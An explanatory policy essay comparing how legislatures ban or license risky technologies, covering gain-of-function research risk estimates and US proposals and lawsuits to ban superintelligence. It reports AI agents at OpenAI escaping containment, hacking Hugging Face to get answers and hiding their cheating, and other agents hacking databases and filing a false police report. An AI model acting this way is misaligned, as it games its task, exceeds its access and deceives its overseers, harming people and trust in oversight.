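*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) makes a strong case for stopping this research. It applies the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics written after the trials of Nazi doctors. Under the code, an experiment may risk human lives only if its humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the danger and cannot be achieved by safer means. A study that could start a pandemic puts the whole world at risk without its consent, so its defenders have to show both that it is useful and that safer research could not produce the same benefit.

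Defenders reply that natural pathogens would keep changing during any pause in research. On this view, stopping the research also leads to deaths, though the victims are as hard to identify as those of a future accident. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argues that the government's broad categories would weaken the country's ability to deal with infectious disease and respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

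The tuberculosis suspensions support the defenders' complaint about broad definitions. They don't undermine Lipsitch and Galvani's argument, which was about a much smaller set of experiments. Someone could accept both arguments and favor a strict ban that covers very few experiments.

### Estimates that differ by a factor of millions

In 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of infections among laboratory workers to estimate the risk of a pandemic. They put the chance of such an infection at about 0.2% a year for each laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. They assumed that an infection with a new pandemic flu virus would have a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year.

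*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis by Michael Selgelid, cites an estimate of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The top figure is for a virus that infects about a third of the world's people and kills 60% of those infected. The expected toll was given as 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year, though multiplying the lowest death toll by the lowest probability gives only 200.

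Fouchier started from the same data and calculated that his H5N1 work would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years.

In 2016 the consultancy Gryphon Scientific completed an assessment for NIH that put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in American gain-of-function research at 0.002% to 0.1%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, doubled this range to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four on the assumption that only a quarter of the research was in the United States.

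| Estimate | What it covers | One pandemic every |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One laboratory, accidents | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| Gryphon Scientific | United States, accidents | 1,000 to 50,000 years |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | World, accidents and misuse | 125 to 6,250 years |
| Fouchier | His own H5N1 research | 33 billion years |

Part of the disagreement comes from the estimates using different units. If 14 laboratories each ran the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, their combined risk would be about 0.14% to 1.4% a year, which overlaps with the 2017 paper's worldwide range of 0.016% to 0.8%. But Fouchier's figure is still at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

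That gap comes mostly from how much he thought his laboratory's special precautions reduced the risk. Suppose each of six precautions stops nine accidents in ten. If they fail independently, only one accident in a million gets past all six. But one mistake can defeat several precautions at once. Scientists take fewer precautions with a sample they think is harmless, and in 2014 the CDC sent out a deadly sample that was thought to be harmless. This makes the figure of 33 billion years hard to believe, although good precautions could still make one laboratory much safer than average.

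The accident data can't settle the argument. American laboratories reported 639 possible releases of listed pathogens and toxins from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. Even if every infection had a 5% chance of spreading, there would be a 57% chance of seeing no spread in 11 cases. Most of the 11 also involved bacteria that rarely pass between people. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), two of Gryphon's assessors, Ritterson and Casagrande, later called for more research on the basic facts of laboratory safety.

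The possible death toll adds more uncertainty. Gryphon's work suggested that an escaped natural flu virus could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Combining that range with the worldwide probabilities in the 2017 paper gives an expected 640 to 640,000 deaths a year. The top figure is close to the upper estimate for seasonal flu, while the bottom one would be a minor public health problem. The benefits are at least as hard to count, so weighing them against the harms can support almost any policy on this research.

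### What COVID-19 changed

The COVID-19 pandemic, which killed at least seven million people, made a laboratory accident easy to imagine, but nobody has established whether research caused it. In June 2025, an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that most of the available evidence pointed to animals as the source, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared enough data. In January 2025, the CIA had said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely.

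The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) states that laboratory incidents "likely caused" both COVID-19 and the 1977 Russian flu. The trade publication Fierce Biotech called the COVID-19 claim unsupported in the headline of its article, *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*. The evidence for the 1977 claim is stronger, because that virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. But it seems to have been an old virus that escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial without having been enhanced.

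The case for tighter rules does not depend on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. An animal-market origin would be little evidence about laboratory risk, because even at 0.8% a year, the highest of the worldwide estimates, the chance of a decade without a laboratory-caused pandemic is 92%. Proof of a laboratory origin would count heavily against the lowest estimates, but it would not necessarily show that gain-of-function research was to blame, since a researcher could have caught an unaltered virus from a bat or a stored sample.

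Salience explains why policy changed after 2020 better than it explains which measure each government chose. The Biden and Trump administrations were responding to the same pandemic and the same unresolved dispute over its origin, yet within a year of each other, Biden's broadened review and Trump's suspended funding. The clearest change between the two decisions was in who held power and what they believed about Wuhan. Scientists also had less influence over the second decision. ASM led a joint letter protesting the suspension of dozens of grants, but many of those grants were still suspended a year later.

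### What writers on AI risk have taken from this

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited human cloning and gain-of-function research as precedents for pausing AI. Gain-of-function research was a weak example because the 2014 pause applied only to federal funding for work on three kinds of virus, and it had ended more than five years before the letter.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). He had told colleagues in 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI policy. If the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after COVID-19, he argued, it would not manage the much harder job of coordinating on AI. He therefore doubted that a smaller AI disaster would frighten governments into preventing a larger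 one, as some people expect.

The 2026 funding ban is some evidence against him, because a government did eventually act. But the ban came more than six years after the pandemic began, and it covers only one country's funding. People also still disagree about what COVID-19 was a warning of. An AI disaster with an undisputed cause might produce a faster response, or at least one that better addresses the cause.

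*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) considers the two risks together, covering general-purpose AI models, biological AI tools and laboratory regulation in the same chapter on prevention. The 2026 federal policy treats computer work and laboratory work differently. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person of concern. Instead, the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A scientist may therefore use federal money to design a dangerous virus on a computer, but a plan to make the virus would be subject to the funding ban or the review of borderline cases.

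## Proposals to ban superintelligence

No country has outlawed superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability across most domains. Since September 2025, scientists, campaigners, two members of Congress and a group of nonprofits have called for bans that differ in what they would cover and how long they would last.

### Two public appeals

More than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, and to enforce them. The organisers left the choice of limits to governments but suggested some. One was a use-based rule against letting AI control nuclear weapons. Another would prohibit systems that can copy themselves without permission, which is closer to a capability-based rule.

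Three months before that deadline, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was still calling for a first agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute organised the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signers, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would therefore be conditional, but the Statement does not specify who would decide when these conditions were met. Its wording appears in a draft bill from Sanders's Senate office (2026) that would halt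 the construction of AI data centres.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which they introduced on 23 September. They were responding partly to an incident at OpenAI that July. More than a thousand AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents also tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office.

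The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

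Suppose evaluators try a system on 100 kinds of mental work. It beats the average adult at 80 of them, beats the best specialists at 25, and equals the specialists at another 20. Under the earlier wording, the system is probably superintelligent by either comparison, because it equals or beats even the specialists at 45 kinds of work, which is a broad range. Under the later wording, it is superintelligent compared with the average adult but not compared with the specialists. The result also depends on who chose the 100 kinds of work.

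Testing a system against the second definition would mean letting it try to overthrow humanity, which nobody can do safely. The bill therefore also bans systems that show any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and companies could not use one internally.

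Separately, the bill would pause work on advanced AI. A summary of the bill defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, which is also the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

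| Part of the bill | What it covers | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems that meet either definition | Prohibition |
| Ban on precursors | Systems that show any listed trait | Prohibition |
| Pause | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | Temporary prohibition |
| Charter and approval | Advanced AI after the pause | Licence |

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forcing a company to dissolve. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

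The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree even on milder AI rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, Casar told a podcast that he wanted a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. The present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it, according to Reason.

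### Asking a court instead

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing their most advanced models further. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or enjoyment (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026)).

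According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence. They describe artificial general intelligence as AI that meets or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains. A system that only matched human intelligence could therefore fall under the order they want, as it would have under the sponsors' first summary of the bill.

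Much of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also lists recent incidents in which AI agents, acting without human control, tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

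The plaintiffs want a court order rather than compensation, so the lawsuit is an attempt to get a ban before the worst harm occurs. It may fail for reasons unrelated to AI. California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that the practice has already cost them money or property, and a judge may think a legislature should make a decision this large. By mid-November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

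States have asked for less. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, but it did not give Florida's request as the reason. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want an order barring self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. That would be a conditional prohibition, and the condition would be hard to meet if, as Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs argue, no reliable method of controlling these systems exists.

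### Why supporters want a ban

Supporters of a ban mainly argue that the loss could be permanent. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, endorsed the bill because he thinks "an existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely result of the current path. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that there would be no second try. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but nobody would be left to do so if the first superintelligence escaped human control and killed everyone.

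Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a safeguard can work on a system too weak to defeat it and then fail on a stronger one. This limits what engineers could learn from a smaller failure such as the escape at OpenAI. OpenAI could shut its agents down and investigate, so the episode did not test what would happen with a system that could prevent this.

Supporters of a ban also argue that after a catastrophe, nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. That is strong evidence against relying on liability or compulsory insurance. By Shavell's reasoning, though, it supports any rule that applies before harm occurs, including a licence as well as a ban.

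Preferring a ban to a licence requires a further reason, and the most convincing is that officials could not tell which applications to approve. A licensing authority needs a test that separates safe systems from dangerous ones. If the companies do not understand their own models, as Sanders and the nonprofits both argue, the authority would have to guess or refuse everyone. This argument supports a ban only until good tests exist, which is closer to what the Statement proposes than to the bill's permanent ban.

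Sanders and Casar also point to the companies' own promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not proceed safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to fulfill these promises. Casar objects to letting companies set limits by their own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry".

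### Objections and replies

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would ban AI that already exists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. The bill covers systems that "greatly" accelerate research, and lawyers could argue about whether this speedup qualifies. It also covers systems that can "automate" research, and the sponsors stated in their press release that current models can do so. The agents that hid their cheating at OpenAI would presumably count as deceptive under the bill, too.

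Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This matters because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A team that suspected its next model might help automate research, and trained it anyway, could be reckless even if it hoped for a different result.

The sponsors could reply that they want companies to stop well short of superintelligence. They have also proposed that the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after fixing it. But some of these capabilities are hard to separate from useful ones. A model that is very good at programming can probably speed up both AI research and work on hospital software. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and praised AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". A ban limited to superintelligence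 would leave many of those benefits available, but the ban on precursors could remove tools that people already use.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more ambitious argument about lost benefits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. Everyone alive today will die, mostly of ageing and disease, and a superintelligence might cure both. Considering only the interests of people now alive, he finds that building it can be worth even a high chance of catastrophe, though often with a short pause near the end of development.

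One reply is that patients choose their own surgery, while a company building superintelligence would risk everyone's life without asking. Another is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. If they count, extinction is far worse than a delay, because after a delay a later generation can still build the technology. But people who die during the delay do lose something real, and supporters of a ban seldom discuss them.

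President Donald Trump objects that rivals would continue. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but the argument also applies to the strongest systems. Some company leaders hold a conditional version of this objection. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. Amodei said the next month that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

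Sanders and Casar's bill would make a global ban an aim of American foreign policy and would use export controls to hold back other countries. Sanders has also urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. If the United States is far ahead, it could stop for a while without being overtaken, and its laboratories are the most likely to reach superintelligence first. That argument weakens with time, because a rival that keeps working will eventually catch up. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country would gain nothing by building one first.

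Even a signed agreement would need inspectors, as governments found with chemical weapons. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wants a deal between Trump and Xi that is "enforceable, verifiable". Inspectors could look for the big data centres full of specialised chips that are needed to train the largest models, since these buildings are hard to hide. The data-centre bill, which Sanders sponsored with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, targets these data centres, so it would be easier to enforce than a rule about what software can do.

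But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a limit on computing power that is adequate one year may be too high the next. Yudkowsky and Soares would start very low, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. That would be safer, but inspectors would have to watch universities and small firms as well as large companies. Counting chips also would not reveal what people did with a finished model. Inspectors would struggle to tell whether a laboratory was using one to write ordinary code or to design its successor.

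### People who want tighter rules but not this ban

Steinhauser said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he did not endorse their ban and asked for "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, his organisation joined the lawsuit to halt frontier development. The two positions may be compatible, because a judge can limit an order to named companies and change it later, whereas the bill's ban is permanent and carries prison terms. Still, halting all development of the most advanced models is not a measured approach, and the escapes and hacks reported that autumn may have changed the organisation's view.

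In a statement on the day the bill was introduced, Khanna called for inspections and safety standards, not a ban. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have the government assess superintelligence and prepare for it. It would direct officials to develop ways to contain dangerous systems and options for oversight, including possible nationalisation. Its definition of superintelligence adds that the AI must be able to operate for long periods in open-ended environments and might modify itself to get around human control (Legisletter's *S. 2938*). A system could therefore be superintelligent under one Senate bill but not the other.

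Support for a ban varies within AI companies. By September 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for more government oversight, according to Fortune. Several employees of leading AI companies went further and endorsed the ban. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the outcome could be extremely good or extremely bad and that people should not gamble on it.

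### When a ban is worth its cost

Much of this disagreement fits into one formula. Suppose a ban gives up a benefit *B* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *q* to *rq*. If the ban works perfectly, *r* is 0, and if it does nothing, *r* is 1. The ban is worth its cost when

*(1 − r)qL > B*.

If the potential loss from superintelligence is 1,000 times as large as the benefit, a fully effective ban is worthwhile in expectation when the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. If the ban removes only a tenth of the risk, that threshold rises to 1%.

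Four invented legislators all accept this rule and the figure of 1,000.

| | Probability of the loss without a ban | Share of the risk a ban removes | Expected loss avoided | Supports a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 10% | 50% | 50 *B* | Yes |
| Brook | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5 *B* | No |
| Cole | 0.05% | 100% | 0.5 *B* | No |
| Dunn | 1% | 20% | 2 *B* | Yes |

Ames and Brook are equally afraid of superintelligence, but Brook opposes a ban because Brook expects other countries to build it anyway. Cole is sure that a ban would work but opposes it because Cole thinks the danger is remote. A treaty with China might persuade only Brook, and another escape by AI agents might persuade only Cole. Dunn is much less worried than Brook but still votes for the ban.

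Real estimates of the risk differ even more. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01%. At that figure, a perfect ban would avoid less than a tenth of what it costs. Amodei's 25% is the chance that the future goes "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. At that figure, a ban would be worthwhile if it removed 0.4% of the risk. Amodei's support for slowing down nevertheless depends on what other countries do, which suggests that he expects little from a ban in one country.

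Some opponents think *r* could be greater than 1, because a ban that careful developers obey and careless ones ignore would make a catastrophe more likely. In that case the ban is never worth having, and a higher *q* makes the ban worse.

The figure of 1,000 is also disputable. Bostrom thinks the benefits could be enormous, at least for people alive now. If the loss is only ten times the benefit, a perfect ban is justified only when the chance of disaster is above 10%, and a ban that removes a tenth of the risk is never justified. If the loss is a million times the benefit, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify a perfect ban. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities for an event that has never happened, so anyone who makes *L* large enough can use the formula to justify banning almost anything.

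So far the formula has compared a ban only with doing nothing. Suppose a ban removes 80% of the risk, while a licensing system removes 60% and gives up only a tenth of the benefit. If the loss is again 1,000 times *B*, the ban is better than doing nothing once *q* is above 0.125%, but better than the licence only once *q* is above 0.45%. Between those figures, the licence is the best of the three options, so showing that a ban is better than doing nothing isn't enough to justify choosing it.

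Many people would reject the calculation altogether. Sanders says that people throughout the world, not a few wealthy company owners, "must determine that future". If building superintelligence without the public's consent is wrong in itself, favourable odds do not make it acceptable.

### What polls show

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of American adults said that AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

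Neither question was about a ban, and "somewhat concerned" is a mild answer. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs, schools or data centres' electricity use, and may want a slower pace without wanting anything banned.

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults with the Statement in October 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, and its wording probably increased the 64% figure, because few people will say they want a powerful technology before it is safe.

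The 64% also combines people who would never allow superintelligence with people who would allow it after proof of safety. The first group might like the permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's bill, while the second group's view is closer to the Statement, or to a very strict licence. The question did not mention any drawback of a ban, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead. Brook, the legislator who fears superintelligence but expects rivals to build it anyway, would tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned and still vote against the bill.

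## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No single feature separates the activities that legislatures have banned from those they allow under conditions. The closest to doing so is the number of lawful uses a ban would prevent, but it has exceptions.

| Case | Instrument chosen or proposed | Identifiable victims | Moral disgust | Lawful uses lost | Clear boundary | Legal antecedent | Organised opposition | Means of detection |
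|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU's original eight bans | Mostly conditional prohibitions | Few | Some | Few, except in policing | No | Partial | Strong from governments | Complaints, supervision |
| Undressing tools (EU) | Prohibition for dedicated apps, conditional prohibition for general tools | Yes | Mixed | Almost none | Yes for dedicated apps | Partial | Weak | Trying the product |
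| Companion and therapy chatbots | Mostly conditional obligations, some bans | Yes | Little | Many | No | Strong for therapy only | Strong | Chat logs, audits, lawsuits |
| Frontier models | Disclosure duties and conditional obligations | No | Little | Very many | No | For the attack, not the model | Strong | Company reports, whistleblowers |
| Chemical weapons | Prohibition, with conditional obligations on industry | Yes by 1993 | Strong | Few | By purpose | Strong | Strong in the 1920s, weak by 1993 | Declarations, inspections |
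| Reproductive cloning | Prohibition in Britain, no federal ban in the US | No | Strong | Almost none | Yes | Strong in Britain | Weak | Genetic tests |
| Gain-of-function research | Case-by-case review, then a funding ban | Disputed | Little | Some | No | Partial | Strong | Grant checks, self-reporting |
| Superintelligence | Prohibition proposed | No | Little | Disputed | No | None | Strong | Data centres visible, software not |

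Several entries are judgement calls. Nobody measured disgust during these debates, so that column relies on what people said. People often give practical reasons for moral objections. Disgust at undressing tools is "mixed" because the EU allows sexual deepfakes of consenting adults but bans child sexual abuse material even when no real child appears. Gas shells had killed nobody when governments first banned them in 1899, but gas had killed many people by 1993. Whether gain-of-function research has victims depends on where COVID-19 came from.

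The entries on legal antecedents depend on what counts as the underlying conduct. Mass murder is a crime everywhere, but there is much less older law on releasing a tool that unintentionally helps a murderer. The entries on lawful uses depend on how broad the ban is. A ban on cloning blocks almost no lawful uses if it covers only reproduction, while a ban on superintelligence blocks many more if it also covers "precursor" traits that today's models already show. Anyone filling in such a table also knows which cases ended in bans, and may notice the features that fit those outcomes.

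### Benefit and harm

The balance of benefit and harm fits more of the cases than any other explanation. Governments banned undressing apps, nerve gas and cloned babies, which had few respectable uses, while most legislatures attached conditions to frontier models and chatbots, which have many. The balance also accounts for cases that combine a ban with permitted uses. The EU lets general image generators stay on sale if they have filters, Britain licensed research cloning, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets plastics makers use phosgene.

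Usefulness does not explain why the EU forbids employers to read their workers' emotions but lets shops read their customers', or why Connecticut and California chose different rules for equally useful chatbots. The American government chose a broader review of gain-of-function research in May 2024 and suspended funding for it in May 2025, though the research was no less useful by then.

A bigger problem is that only half of the explanation seems to fit the cases. Legislatures responded fairly consistently to the benefits a ban would eliminate, but much less consistently to the size of the harm it might prevent. If they had started with the threats that could kill the most people, they would have dealt with pathogens and frontier models long before undressing apps.

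A legislator could defend this order. The chance of a catastrophe is disputed, and even a very large harm favours a ban over a licence only if the ban would prevent more of that harm than a licence would. But people can also picture losing a product they use today more easily than a small fall in the probability of a disaster. The pattern could therefore come from careful weighing or from psychology, the supposed rival explanation.

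### Victims, salience and disgust

Whether a harm has identifiable victims does not reliably predict whether a legislature will ban it or regulate it by conditions. Bereaved parents testified to senators about chatbots, and the states responded mostly with conditions. Cloning had no victims, and Britain banned it in 13 days. Women whom Grok had undressed in images helped to bring about the EU's ban, but Congress responded to similar victims by punishing people who publish the pictures, without restricting the tools that make them.

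Disgust explains the bans somewhat better. People expressed it most strongly about gas and cloning, and those cases produced the most absolute bans. But both were also easy to give up, so disgust may have added little. Members of Congress found reproductive cloning as repellent as British MPs did, yet Congress passed no law against it.

Frontier models had no known victims and got conditions, as this explanation predicts. The research on dread would have predicted something stricter, though.

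Salience explains when legislatures and governments act much better than it explains which kind of rule they choose. Dolly the sheep, the Grok pictures, the mishaps at federal laboratories and the escape of OpenAI's agents each came shortly before a new rule or bill, but these were not all of the same kind. After Dolly and the laboratory mishaps, the White House restricted federal funding. The Grok pictures led to a partly conditional ban in the EU, and the agents' escape helped to prompt a bill that combines a ban with a licence. The experiments on victims' stories did not offer people a choice between kinds of rule, so they give no reason to expect a more uniform response.

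### Organised interests

Well-organised opponents weakened several bans. European governments restored the exceptions for live facial recognition, and governors in California and New York blocked the release rule for frontier models after companies lobbied against it. Almost nobody spoke up for the operators of undressing sites. Lobbying can also produce a ban, and may have done so in Illinois, where social workers supported the law on AI therapy.

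But organised groups often lose. Newsom signed SB 53 even though eight business groups opposed it. Microbiologists protested when the American government suspended their grants in 2025, but many of the grants were still suspended a year later. European employers are well organised too, but the EU banned them from using emotion recognition on their staff.

Reproductive cloning in the United States is a different kind of exception. No industry protected it, so a theory about opposition predicts that a ban would pass easily, but Congress never passed one. An explanation has to account for everyone whose votes a bill needs, including people who want the bill to go further.

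The proposed ban on superintelligence has much wealthier opponents. According to Roll Call, Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill has not come to a vote, so it is not yet clear how much those objections matter.

### Existing law and constitutional limits

An older law can make a ban easier to write. Illinois extended its rules on unlicensed therapists to software, Britain already licensed work on embryos, and the diplomats who banned gas could build on old rules against poison. But an older law can also make a ban seem unnecessary, as in 2021, when the European Commission left most manipulation of adults off its list of banned AI practices because other laws already dealt with it. A precedent is therefore not much help in predicting a ban unless one knows how lawmakers will use it.

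Frontier models are the hardest case for this explanation. Murder has long been illegal, yet no legislature has banned models because they might help a murderer. Murder law targets the killer rather than the toolmaker, but that alone does not explain the difference, because the old laws on fake intimate images also targeted the people who made or shared them, and the EU still extended the prohibition to companies selling the tools.

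Constitutional limits make clearer predictions but apply to fewer cases. They help explain why the AI Act leaves out national security, and probably why Congress punishes publishing fake nudes but does not ban the apps that make them. They cannot explain why New York banned flattery by children's chatbots while California, under the same First Amendment, required reasonable measures against it.

### Definition and detection

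The idea that legislatures ban what they can define fits only some of these cases. Britain could describe reproductive cloning in 15 words, and officials can recognise an undressing app from its advertising. But the EU banned practices it could define only roughly, and the American government stopped funding gain-of-function research without settling what the term covers.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) illustrates on a small scale how much room such wording leaves for interpretation. Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each translated the EU's ban on sorting people by their biometric data into formal rules, and the two sets of rules gave different results for an edge case. Judges might do better, and they can consider the law's purpose as well as its text. Still, the ban's exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired data and for policing leave them plenty to disagree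 about.

The ability to detect violations seems to matter more to whether a ban works than to whether governments adopt one. Governments banned biological weapons without setting up an inspectorate. The chemical weapons treaty needed inspectors because phosgene can be used both to make plastics and as a weapon, so outsiders could not easily check a promise not to make weapons.

The destruction of a forbidden AI model would be harder to check than the destruction of a stockpile of gas. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article about court orders and AI, points out that outsiders cannot readily confirm that a company has deleted a model. Someone can quickly copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and further training can make the copy hard to recognise. Courts that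 order a deletion therefore depend on the company's sworn statement unless they can check independently.

### Where the explanations overlap

Many of the features in the table tend to occur together. A general-purpose technology such as a frontier model has many lawful uses, so it has customers and investors who will defend it, and its dangerous uses are hard to separate from its ordinary ones. An undressing app has one use and few defenders, and it is easy to define. Usefulness, lobbying and ease of definition all predict a ban on the app and conditions on the model, so comparing these two cases cannot show which factor mattered.

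Adding a few more cases would not solve this. Even if each of the seven features could only be present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and there are only eight cases. The cases are also not fully independent, because legislators copy one another's bills. Every case got as far as an official rule or a bill, so the comparison cannot explain why some harms never get a law.

The most informative cases are those in which the features do not all occur together. Emotion recognition at borders is of doubtful use but has powerful defenders, and the EU's ban does not cover it, which supports the explanation based on organised interests. Tuberculosis research is useful and has organised defenders, but the American government still suspended funding for some of it. That counts against both usefulness and organised interests as explanations, though a broad definition may have covered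 the research unintentionally.

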